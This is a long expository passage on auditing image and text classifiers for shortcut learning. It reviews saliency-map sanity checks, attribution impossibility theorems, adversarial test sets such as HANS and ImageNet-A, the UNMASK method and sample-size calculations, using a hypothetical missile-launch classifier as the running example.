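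The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized, as they should. *Guided backpropagation*, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back, produced nearly the same map with or without the trained weights, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. An analyst using either of these two methods would have got nearly the same explanation for a trained network as for one with random weights.

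Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of the scores became scrambled almost as soon as the randomisation began, but their sizes stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had lost their weights. Both integrated gradients and gradient times input multiply by the input itself, so the input's structure appears in the map even if the gradient is random. (A track has the same problem if its features are on different scales: an altitude of 100,000 metres will get a large score from almost any set of weights.)

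In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, and maps from integrated gradients still looked plausible. The researchers also found that such maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained model.

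One response was to repair the methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) confirmed that LRP maps kept the structure of a bird after several blocks of the network were randomised, and proposed a modification that removes much of that structure. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) instead questioned the test, arguing that its results depend on the training data. Its experiments used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. The objection is serious because a photograph of a single bird against a plain sky contains little else for any method to highlight. The experiments show that guided backpropagation can succeed on some tasks, but an auditor would still have to know in advance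 that theirs was one of them.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified responds when the network's weights are randomised. It also suggested that random weights make the network's output less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients, so some of the change that counts as passing the sanity check may be noise. Another critique, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), came from a group that includes developers of LRP.

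*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still used the test. It randomised the layers of a new type of image network, found that the network's maps changed greatly, and took this as a sign that the maps highlight the regions the model uses. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless speckles would also pass, with different weights giving different speckles. Failing the test is a good reason to reject a method for auditing, but passing is only a minimum requirement.

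### Cues that nobody suspects

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues ran experiments that were closer to an auditor's job. They planted one of three cues in the training pictures: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The tasks were to estimate a child's stage of growth from a hand X-ray, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They then added the cue to pictures that a classifier had assigned to other classes and counted how often its answer switched to the class paired with the cue. They considered a classifier to rely on the cue if it switched more than 85% of the time, and to be sound if it switched less than 10% of the time.

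They compared each saliency map with an ideal map that marks only the tag. Their measure of visual similarity is close to zero for unrelated images, and they treat values of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. All the pictures behind the figures below contained the tag:

| Method | Hand X-rays, classifier uses tag | Hand X-rays, classifier ignores tag | Dog breeds, classifier uses tag | Dog breeds, classifier ignores tag |
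|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.)

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the classifier relied on it. For dog breeds, the gradient map of the classifier that did not rely on the tag was slightly closer to the ideal "tag only" map than that of the classifier that did. Methods that respond to edges may mark the tag simply because it is a small object with sharp edges. An auditor who accepted these maps as proof would reject good classifiers along with faulty ones. Background blur caused the opposite problem, since all the methods struggled to reveal it even though the researchers knew what to look for.

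An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may never examine a picture that has one, so the researchers also compared maps from faulty and sound classifiers on pictures without the tag. On the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The researchers concluded that the maps don't reveal an unknown cue. That conclusion is questionable for the three methods with low scores, because on the researchers' own scale those scores mean the two classifiers produced rather different maps.

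However, maps from two sound classifiers can also differ. *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts* (2023) trained two networks in the same way on clean data and got different saliency scores from them. Networks trained with a shortcut generally differed more from the clean ones, which the paper takes as a sign that saliency can identify shortcuts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied more directly to Adebayo and colleagues. It proposed a measure for comparing all kinds of explanation and claimed that some may detect unknown cues. Both papers leave a practical problem, because the suspect classifier has to be compared with a clean one, and a developer who could train a clean one would probably use it instead.

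Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether explanations helped people. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants about possible spurious cues and left the others uninformed. The table shows the median ratings:

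| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

SmoothGrad maps lowered the typical rating of the faulty classifier from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop anyone from deploying the classifier. The only rating below 3 came from people given both a warning and TCAV scores. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes, so somebody has to think of the concept first.

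Based on these results, the paper advises auditors to check a suspected visible cue by choosing inputs that contain it and computing the saliency map for the class associated with it. For launches, that means mapping the "missile" score on tracks from missile ranges. Maps of space launchers leaving coastal spaceports could fail to show that the classifier relies on the cue.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes a more systematic way to test for a suspected shortcut. Its method trains a second classifier to recognise the suspected attribute, such as the hospital, and ranks regions of the image by their importance to each classifier. If the first classifier uses the shortcut, the two rankings should agree. The method needs no marked-up regions, and it produces a statistic for a whole dataset rather than an impression from one map. But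 the rankings could also agree when the classifier isn't using the shortcut, if the intended and spurious cues lie in the same part of the image. In an infrared image, a missile's exhaust and the ground around its launch site may be only a few pixels apart.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Some of these failures have a mathematical explanation. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output at the baseline. It is *linear* if, for any model that adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations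 of the other features.

Suppose a classifier's score depends only on how far east the launch site is, and the baseline is at 0 km. By completeness, the attribution to location must equal $f(x)-f(0)$. In one classifier, the score is 2 everywhere. In a second, it falls from 2 at the baseline to 0 at 50 km, then climbs steadily, passing 2 again at 100 km. For a launch at 100 km, the attribution to location is zero in both classifiers. Yet moving the site another 10 km east would leave the first classifier's score unchanged and raise the second's by 0.4.

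The general theorem concerns any test that uses only the attribution to decide whether a classifier responds to changes in a feature. Its *specificity* is the chance that it clears a classifier that ignores the feature, and its *sensitivity* is the chance that it catches one that responds, each taken for the classifier on which the test does worst. If the possible classifiers include enough functions made of straight pieces, which neural networks easily do, then

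$$\text{specificity}\ \le\ 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, so no such test is guaranteed to do better than chance. The proof works because a model's behaviour between the input and a distant baseline can be adjusted to produce any attribution, whatever the model does near the input.

Training may not produce worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks on five datasets of numerical records and three of images, with ten networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output responded more than usual. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance at predicting this in almost every case. On the numerical records, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, though not reliably. On images, every method was close to chance, but each feature was a single pixel. People who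 use heat maps look for regions, such as a source tag, so the image experiments may understate what the maps can show.

The theorem doesn't cover sufficiently small changes, for which the plain gradient gives the right answer, or linear models, which the common methods all describe correctly. The launch classifier is linear in its log-odds, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The 63% and 37% describe its log-odds exactly, but an auditor would still be wrong to take them as shares of its decisions.

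*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that Bilodeau and colleagues suggest no clear way forward. It proves its own impossibility result, for simple functions with one group of correlated features, but shows that attribution can work if the method scores whole groups of features. A developer could score latitude, longitude and heading as one group called "place". To do that for an image, they would need to know which pixels belong together.

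*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features, such as place and motion, can be faithful, stable and complete. The proof assumes only that several models fit the data about equally well while using the features differently, much like the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. A ranking that accurately describes each model will then change when the developer retrains. An audit report on one launch classifier may therefore not apply to its replacement, even if both have the same accuracy.

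Bilodeau and colleagues do recommend an alternative, which is to change the feature and run the model again. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest change in output that matters, $\delta$ the range over which the feature may vary and $L$ the fastest rate at which the output can change. A test with $n$ random queries never accuses a model that ignores the feature, and its sensitivity is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

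With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and $L=1$, five queries give 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together, and the researchers estimate about 20,000 for ten pixels. Location takes up only a few numbers in a track, so testing a launch classifier this way would take few queries.

### Looking inside the network, and describing cues in words

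Recent work tries to go beyond heat maps of single inputs. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) introduces a *neuron spurious score*, which measures how much an individual unit depends on spurious features. In both convolutional networks and vision transformers, the spurious features were only partly separate from the others, and the degree of separation varied between designs. A developer who switched off the units that encode the launch site would therefore probably also remove some information about the missile.

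An earlier score with almost the same name can miss a complete reversal in a unit's preferences because of how it is calculated. *Deephys* (2023) averages a unit's response to each class, once on familiar data and once on data from elsewhere, and computes the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of averages. The score is $1-|\rho|$, which ignores the sign of $\rho$, so a unit scores zero whether its ranking of the classes stays the same or is exactly reversed. With only two classes, such as missile and launcher, $\rho$ is always +1 or −1 unless there are ties, so every unit would score zero.

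*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for describing a classifier's cues in words. It is designed for classifiers that outsiders can only query. A language model writes a short description, an image generator draws it, and the classifier returns its probability for the target class. Language models then revise the description to raise that probability. For bias audits, another model lists the visible details in the pictures that the classifier accepts with high confidence, and the method reports the most frequent ones. On Waterbirds, this gave "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds.

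UNBOX produces words, which are easier to act on than coloured patches, and it needs neither the classifier's weights nor its training data. Its result on Waterbirds is not conclusive, because an image generator trained on ordinary photographs will usually draw ducks on water. "Water" could then be frequent in the accepted pictures even if the classifier used only the duck. Running UNBOX on a classifier trained with balanced backgrounds would show how much of the result comes from the generator. The researchers checked the descriptions indirectly by using them to sort the training pictures into groups and retraining, and worst-group accuracy reached 88.6%. This shows that the words helped find the exceptions, but it doesn't prove what the original classifier used.

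UNBOX is also slow. A search can take 1,000 steps of about 15 seconds each on two high-end processors, or a little over four hours per class, though it may often stop earlier. For launches, a flight simulator would have to replace the image generator, and settings such as the launch site, heading and engine thrust would replace the descriptions. The simulator's biases could then skew the result, just as the generator's can.

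### When a map should change an auditor's mind

How much an auditor should learn from a saliency map depends on how often the same map would appear if the classifier were sound. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a launch classifier relies on place, and a map highlights place. Suppose also that the method highlights it for 90% of classifiers that rely on it. If it does so for 60% of sound classifiers too, the probability rises only to

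$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.6}\approx 27\%$$

If it does so for only 10% of sound classifiers, the probability rises to 69%. These figures are invented, but the dog-breed results suggest that the false alarm rate can be high. Developers can estimate that rate by training a few control classifiers on simulated flights in which location doesn't help predict the label, then computing the same heat maps for them. Few published heat maps include such a control.

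A saliency map with nothing suspicious on it is even weaker evidence that a classifier is sound when the shortcut may be diffuse, like the background blur. If a method reveals only 30% of such shortcuts and raises false alarms 10% of the time, a clean map lowers the probability that the classifier uses one from 20% to about 16%. A heat map centred on the rocket's exhaust is therefore a weak reason to approve a launch classifier.

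Saliency maps are most useful for suggesting what to test. Nobody had thought of the padding around the aeroplanes until software grouped the maps, and changing the padding was then enough to confirm the problem. A false lead adds only one extra test, so even a method with many false alarms can be worth running at this stage. Before rejecting or approving a classifier, though, the auditor should change the suspected cue and see whether its answers change.

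## Held-out adversarial sets: building tests that break the shortcut

An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on a cue can test it on examples where the cue points to the wrong answer. A *held-out adversarial set* is a collection of such examples that developers keep out of training. For the launch classifier, it would contain missiles flown from spaceports and space launchers flown from missile ranges. The birds on swapped backgrounds were a test of this kind, but the researchers had planted that cue, while developers of a real classifier have to build the test around a cue that got into the data by accident.

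The word "adversarial" also describes a different test, in which an attacker makes a model give a wrong answer by changing a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, point out that such an attack tries to change the model's answer while the right answer stays the same, whereas their own tests change the right answer and check whether the model's answer changes with it. Resistance to one kind of test doesn't carry over to the other. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, found that training networks on pictures altered in this way made them worse at classifying difficult, unaltered photographs.

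### Rare cases and withheld sources

The most direct method is to list every combination of label and cue, find those missing from the training data, and collect examples of them. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes ObjectNet, a test set whose makers collected photographs through crowd workers while controlling each object's background, rotation and viewpoint. The photographs are real, so they contain no traces of editing. This method is slow for launches because testers can't arrange for a missile to be launched from a spaceport.

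Developers can build a test from data they already have by withholding a whole source. They remove every launch from one site, train on the rest, test on the removed launches, and repeat for each site. Beery and colleagues did this with camera locations, and Zech and colleagues did it with hospitals.

Testing on a launch site withheld from training shows whether the classifier depends on having seen that site, but it can miss a broader version of the same cue. Suppose the classifier has learned that missiles fly from inland and space launchers from the coast. If the developers withhold an inland missile range, the classifier will do well on it because the shortcut still works there. They need to withhold a site where that pattern fails, such as the missile base from which converted missiles have carried satellites.

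Testers can also withhold every version of one missile design from training. This is a good test of how the classifier would handle the first flight of an unknown missile. A low score is hard to interpret, though, because that design may accelerate differently from the others.

### Changing one feature

To build a *contrast set*, an expert takes ordinary test examples and makes small edits that change the correct answer but leave everything else the same, including any spurious cues. In one of Gardner and colleagues' examples, a model has to say whether a sentence is true of two photographs of dogs, and the expert changes "two" to "three" in the sentence. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten language datasets, mostly with the people who had created those datasets. For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, so a thousand examples took one person about a week.

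They also scored *consistency*, the share of sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right. The table shows five of the ten results. The measures differ between tasks, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

| Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Is this argument for or against the claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
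| Is this sentence true of these two pictures? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Questions that need arithmetic on a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Which word does this phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The edited examples might just have been harder. The researchers checked this by testing one another on four of the datasets, and their scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points. On the film reviews, their scores fell by 0.4 points and the model's by 9.6.

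Each film-review set pairs an original review with an edited version, one positive and one negative. The model got 6.2% of originals and 15.8% of edited reviews wrong, and it got at least one review wrong in 22.2% of pairs. The two error rates add up to 22.0%, so the model almost never got both reviews in a pair wrong, assuming it did as well on these originals as on the full test. In about a fifth of pairs, then, it got exactly one review wrong, which means it gave both reviews the same label even though the edits had reversed the meaning.

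Consistency, the share of pairs in which both answers are right, would clearly show whether the launch classifier relies on location or motion. A simulator could fly a missile and a space launcher from the same site on the same heading. A classifier that relies on location would give both the same answer, so its accuracy would be 50%, which could be mistaken for guessing, but its consistency would be zero. One that relies on motion and is right 85% of the time would be consistent on about 72% of pairs (0.85²), assuming its errors are independent.

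The edit can also change the cue while the right answer stays the same. Researchers call the result a *counterfactual pair*. For launches, the simulator would fly the same missile from two sites. If the classifier's answer changes, the site must have caused it, provided the simulator changed nothing else that matters.

### Keeping what models get wrong

Developers can build a test set without having a cue in mind by selecting examples that an existing model gets wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A this way, from photographs that people had labelled and posted online. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 pictures. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each picture, and discarded the picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. That left 8,925 pictures. A second filter limited how often the same mistake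 could appear and left 1,452, from which they picked 80 clear pictures by hand.

The full set has 7,500 pictures in 200 classes. DenseNet-121, which played no part in selecting the pictures, got about 2% of them right. Ordinary classifiers get at least 90% on the usual pictures of those classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% on ImageNet-A. DenseNet-121 therefore shares many weaknesses with the network used to select the pictures, even though their designs differ. After looking through tens of thousands of candidates, the researchers reported several likely shortcuts, such as calling a picture "hummingbird" because it shows a feeder, or "shovel" because it shows snow.

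The 2% is a poor guide to how often a network fails in ordinary use, because the 80 dragonfly pictures are one in a thousand of those the researchers began with. It also doesn't measure reliance on any particular cue, because the background, an odd pose or poor light can each make a dragonfly hard to recognise.

Adversarial NLI (natural language inference) applies the same idea to text, but people write the examples instead of drawing them from an archive. In NLI, a model reads one sentence, the *premise*, and decides whether a second, the *hypothesis*, must be true (entailment), can't be true (contradiction) or might be true (neutral). Annotators write pairs to fool the current model, then developers train a new one and repeat the process over several rounds. *HypoNLI* (2020) notes that methods like this make annotation slower and more expensive.

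### Hiding the evidence

If a classifier still answers correctly when it can't see the evidence it is supposed to use, it must be using some other cue. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone. Without the premise, the classifier should not be able to tell whether a hypothesis follows from it.

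| Test set | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, familiar kinds of text | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The clues came from the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. They had to write one sentence of each type for a given premise, and they found quick ways to do it. To contradict a premise, they often added "nobody" or "never", or said that somebody was sleeping, which rules out most activities. To write something that must be true, they replaced "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, since SNLI's worked example turned two dogs in a field into animals outdoors.

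This test can show that the data contain a shortcut, but a model that reads both sentences may not use it. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test set into pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right ("Easy") and pairs that it got wrong ("Hard"). The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part. They concluded that most of the models' success came from Easy pairs, but that is partly because most pairs are Easy. Easy pairs make up 67% of the test and supply 72% of the best model's correct answers. The 21-point gap is better evidence that the model uses the shortcut. By the formula for planted cues, the gap would mean that the model decides about one case in five from the hypothesis alone, or fewer if Hard pairs are also difficult for other reasons.

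For launches, the tester would hide the motion and give a classifier only the site and heading. In the invented archive, the classifier would still score 95%. A low score would not have shown that the archive was free of shortcuts, however, because a model can use some cues only by comparing two parts of the input. For example, hiding the premise can't reveal a rule that depends on how many words the two sentences share.

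### The HANS test

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test for a rule they suspected models of using, which is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. The rule works for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor", which does imply "The actor paid the judge". It fails for "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words but doesn't imply that hypothesis. In the MultiNLI training set, they counted 2,158 examples that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it. Of those 261, 133 had a negation in the premise that was missing from the hypothesis, so a model could explain them away with another simple rule.

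Their test set, HANS, covers three versions of the rule: the hypothesis reuses words from the premise in any order, copies an unbroken stretch of it, or copies a complete clause. For each version they wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose the vocabulary so that every sentence was plausible, and used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the relevant constructions in the models' training data. HANS combines "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single answer, so guessing would score 50%.

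| Model | MultiNLI test | HANS, rule right | Rule wrong: shared words | Rule wrong: stretch | Rule wrong: clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM (reads words in order) | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN (uses grammatical structure) | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT (pretrained on a large body of text) | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

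BERT averaged about 55% over all of HANS, which looks like guessing. But the separate scores show that it was nearly always right when the rule worked and nearly always wrong when it didn't. A launch-detection test likewise needs both kinds of cases, with a separate score for each.

Three linguists scored 97% on a sample of HANS. Crowd workers averaged 76%, well below the 92% that others had reported for MultiNLI, so HANS is harder for people too. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the right answer was "entailment" (75%) or not (77%), so their errors didn't come from the same rule. (The researchers had discarded slightly more than half of the participants for failing control questions.)

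McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training set. BERT's pretraining had given it information about subjects and objects, yet it failed on every example where the two were swapped. The first model in the table is an exception because it ignores word order, so it couldn't solve those examples with any training data.

### How newer models do

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) retrained BERT and its successor RoBERTa on MultiNLI in the ordinary way. BERT scored about 52% on HANS and RoBERTa 74%. If both still get nearly every entailed pair right, RoBERTa gets about half of the non-entailed pairs right and BERT about one in twenty. RoBERTa was trained on far more text than BERT, which seems to have helped, but it dates from 2019 and is small by present standards.

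Larger language models also have trouble after training on little data. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that LLaMA and Qwen models, fine-tuned on a small part of MultiNLI, correctly classified 39.2% and 45.1% of the HANS pairs without entailment. These scores are well above BERT's score of about 12% in 2019, but still below the 50% expected from random guessing. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), language models mostly did better on inference pairs that shared more wording. This evidence is weaker because the paper compares existing pairs and their paraphrases, and longer sentences were also associated with lower scores.

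Ravuru and Srivastava retrained versions of BERT and RoBERTa to resist shortcuts, and report that these models scored between about 23% and 32% on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI. Guessing among the three answers would score about 33%. Models can score below that because the annotators kept pairs that had fooled a similar model.

The hypothesis-only clues also remain in SNLI, since the dataset has not been rewritten. According to *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a model that reads only the hypotheses still associates "not" and "nobody" with contradiction.

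None of these scores are for the largest language models of 2026, which people often use without fine-tuning. Running HANS on those models would be easy, but the results would be hard to interpret because the set has been public since 2019 and may be in their training data.

### UNMASK: finding cues and checking whether the model uses them

HANS began with three researchers' suspicion about one rule. UNMASK automates both the suspicion and the test, in four steps:

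1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each as a one-line program that returns true or false, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation".
2. Software runs the programs on 5,000 examples and keeps the patterns that go with a label, provided that the link also holds in a part of the data set aside for checking.
3. For each pattern, the software looks at examples where the pattern is present but the label is a different one, and checks whether the model still leans towards the associated label.
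4. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, and another language model checks the answer. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, UNMASK concludes that the classifier uses the pattern.

On MultiNLI, UNMASK narrowed 625 proposals to 10 patterns, including the shared words and negations that earlier researchers had found by hand. It concluded that BERT used nine of the 10 and RoBERTa six. A discovery run, including the rewriting, cost under $10 in fees. The table shows four of the patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

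| Pattern and associated label | Odds ratio | Pairs tested | Fall for BERT, in points | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words: entailment | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis: contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "And" or "but" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis: contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | 6.7 | Yes | No |
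| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis: contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | No | No |

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a strong correlation in the data does not prove that a model relies on it, because neither model used the pattern with the strongest link to a label. The principle is right, but this row is weak evidence for it. BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points, more than for the pattern in the row above, but with only 27 pairs the drop was not statistically significant. Relative to the scatter in the data, the effect was slightly larger than the one for negation, which was significant with 421 pairs. An effect of the same size would have been significant with about 70 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the test had little statistical power but still count the pattern as unused. RoBERTa's results are more convincing, because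 three patterns that BERT used changed RoBERTa's probability by less than 3 points on the same rewritten examples.

When a person checked 50 of the rewritten NLI pairs, 5 no longer clearly had the original answer. Even a perfect classifier should give the old label a lower probability on such pairs, and if that probability collapsed on all of them, the average would fall by up to 10 points with no shortcut involved. RoBERTa's average would presumably have fallen too, but it hardly did for those three patterns, so faulty rewriting probably doesn't explain the other model's fall on them. For the patterns that both models seem to use, faulty rewriting may still account for some of the measured fall. The rewriting also removes several patterns at once when they occur together, so each figure is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes.

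On film reviews, UNMASK found words such as "terrible" and "superb" that strongly predicted the label, but concluded that BERT relied on none of the 13 patterns it could test. Removing these patterns while keeping the review's opinion changed BERT's predicted probability by less than one point on average. This was one training run of one model, but it shows that the method can rule out a suspected cue as well as confirm one.

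People still have to decide whether a cue is spurious. In online comments labelled for toxicity, removing insults like "idiot" had the largest effect of any pattern, and insults are arguably part of what "toxic" means. The method also misses anything that a short program can't express, such as a writer's style. This might matter less for launches, since "launched north of this latitude, heading east" is easy to write as a program, and a flight simulator could do the rewriting.

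### How many cases a test needs

A test for a gross shortcut can be tiny. Suppose a sound launch classifier gets 85% of unusual launches right, as the motion rule did in the worked example. The probability that it gets five out of five wrong is

$$0.15^5\approx 0.00008$$

A classifier that always goes by location gets all five wrong. Five failures are therefore about 13,000 times as likely from that classifier as from a sound one. This assumes that the five launches are independent. If they all involved the same type of converted missile on the same flight path, a sound classifier might fail on all five together, with a probability closer to 15%.

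Partial reliance on place takes more test launches to detect. If the classifier follows place in 30% of cases and is 85% accurate in the rest, it gets about 60% of launches from unusual places right. The tester needs about 16 such launches to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from 85%, with the usual 5% risk of wrongly flagging a classifier that doesn't rely on place. If the classifier follows place in only 10% of cases, the tester needs about 125.

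Showing that a classifier works is harder than showing that it doesn't. The calculation that limited False Track Reduction's miss rate also gives the number of unusual missiles, $n$, that a classifier must detect without a miss to support a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence:

$$0.95^{\,n}\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}=58.4$$

So it takes 59 missiles without a miss. The number increases if the tester decides beforehand to allow a miss or two:

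| Detection rate to support | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Good classifiers will often fail the strict version. One that detects 97% of unusual missiles has a 17% chance of detecting all 59, and one that detects 99% has a 55% chance. A developer who expects an occasional miss should plan for the larger test from the start.

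The invented archive has 25 missiles from unusual places. Testing on all 25 would support a detection rate of at least 89% if the classifier missed none, but it would leave none of them for training.

Generated examples can make a test look bigger than it is. HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs but only 30 templates, so BERT's failure on a thousand pairs from one template is mostly evidence about one construction. Simulating 59 flights of one missile with slightly different winds creates the same problem.

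### Where these tests go wrong

Most of these sets test only a cue that somebody thought of. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets, like ordinary test sets, can reveal a fault but can't confirm that a model is sound. It helps to search more widely, using a model that picks out hard examples, a program like UNMASK, or saliency analysis. A saliency map can help testers choose which launches to collect or simulate. The adversarial set then measures how often the classifier is wrong, with a known margin of error, which the map can't do.

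Choosing examples because one model failed on them can bias a comparison against that model. ResNet-50 does badly on ImageNet-A by construction, so a new network that beats it there is not necessarily better. Hendrycks and colleagues found that other architectures also did badly on these images, but they note that in an earlier language test, even a weaker model did not reliably fail on the examples BERT got wrong. Gardner and colleagues keep models out of the process for this reason. Developers who filter with models can use several and exclude the ones they plan to compare.

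Written or simulated cases bring cues of their own. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) asked language models to write inference examples in place of crowd workers, and classifiers that read only the hypotheses could still predict the labels. A classifier trained on one language model's examples did much better on another's than on the crowd-written SNLI dataset, so the models' examples seem to share cues. Testers therefore can't assume that a second simulator will expose the faults of the first, especially if both rely on the same intelligence estimates. Deleting suspicious examples can also backfire. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if developers remove every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. A better check is to make the same kind of edit as the adversarial test but keep the cue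 intact, as Xiao and colleagues did by swapping in backgrounds from the same class, and see how much accuracy falls.

Repeated use gradually turns a test into training data. McCoy and colleagues showed an extreme case by adding 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to BERT's training set, after which BERT scored 100% on HANS. When they left out some templates, the results were mixed. Before the extra training, BERT was right on every passive example where the correct answer was entailment. After training that included only the misleading passives, where the correct answer is "no entailment", it got all the entailment examples wrong, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means "no entailment". Although the full set of additions produced a perfect HANS score, on another group's test of word order it raised accuracy from 28% to 73% on short sentences where the overlap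 rule fails, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

A test set becomes less reliable when developers use it to choose between versions of a classifier, even if they never train on it. Suppose they build 20 versions of a launch classifier, each with a true detection rate of exactly 95%, and test them all on the same 59 missiles. Each version has about a 5% chance of detecting all 59, so if their errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. The developers would probably choose that version, but its perfect score would no longer support the claim of 95%. To prevent this, a separate team can keep the test set hidden from the developers and score only the final version. New launches from unusual places also make good test cases, as long as someone records the classifier's answer before adding them to the training archive.

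## Trials of corrections: what happens after a shortcut is found

In the invented launch archive, weighting the four groups equally raised accuracy on unusual launches from 0% to 85%. Trained networks are harder to repair, partly because they can memorise the exceptions. Researchers have proposed many other corrections. How well these work depends largely on whether developers can mark the cue in their data and whether any training examples contradict it.

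### Giving more weight to the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the worst-group loss instead of the average:

$$\min_{f}\ \max_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\mid g\big]$$

Delzer and Bender's *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that the training algorithm gives each group a weight and raises the weight of groups with a high loss, so training concentrates on them. In the launch example, this leads to the same rule as equal weighting.

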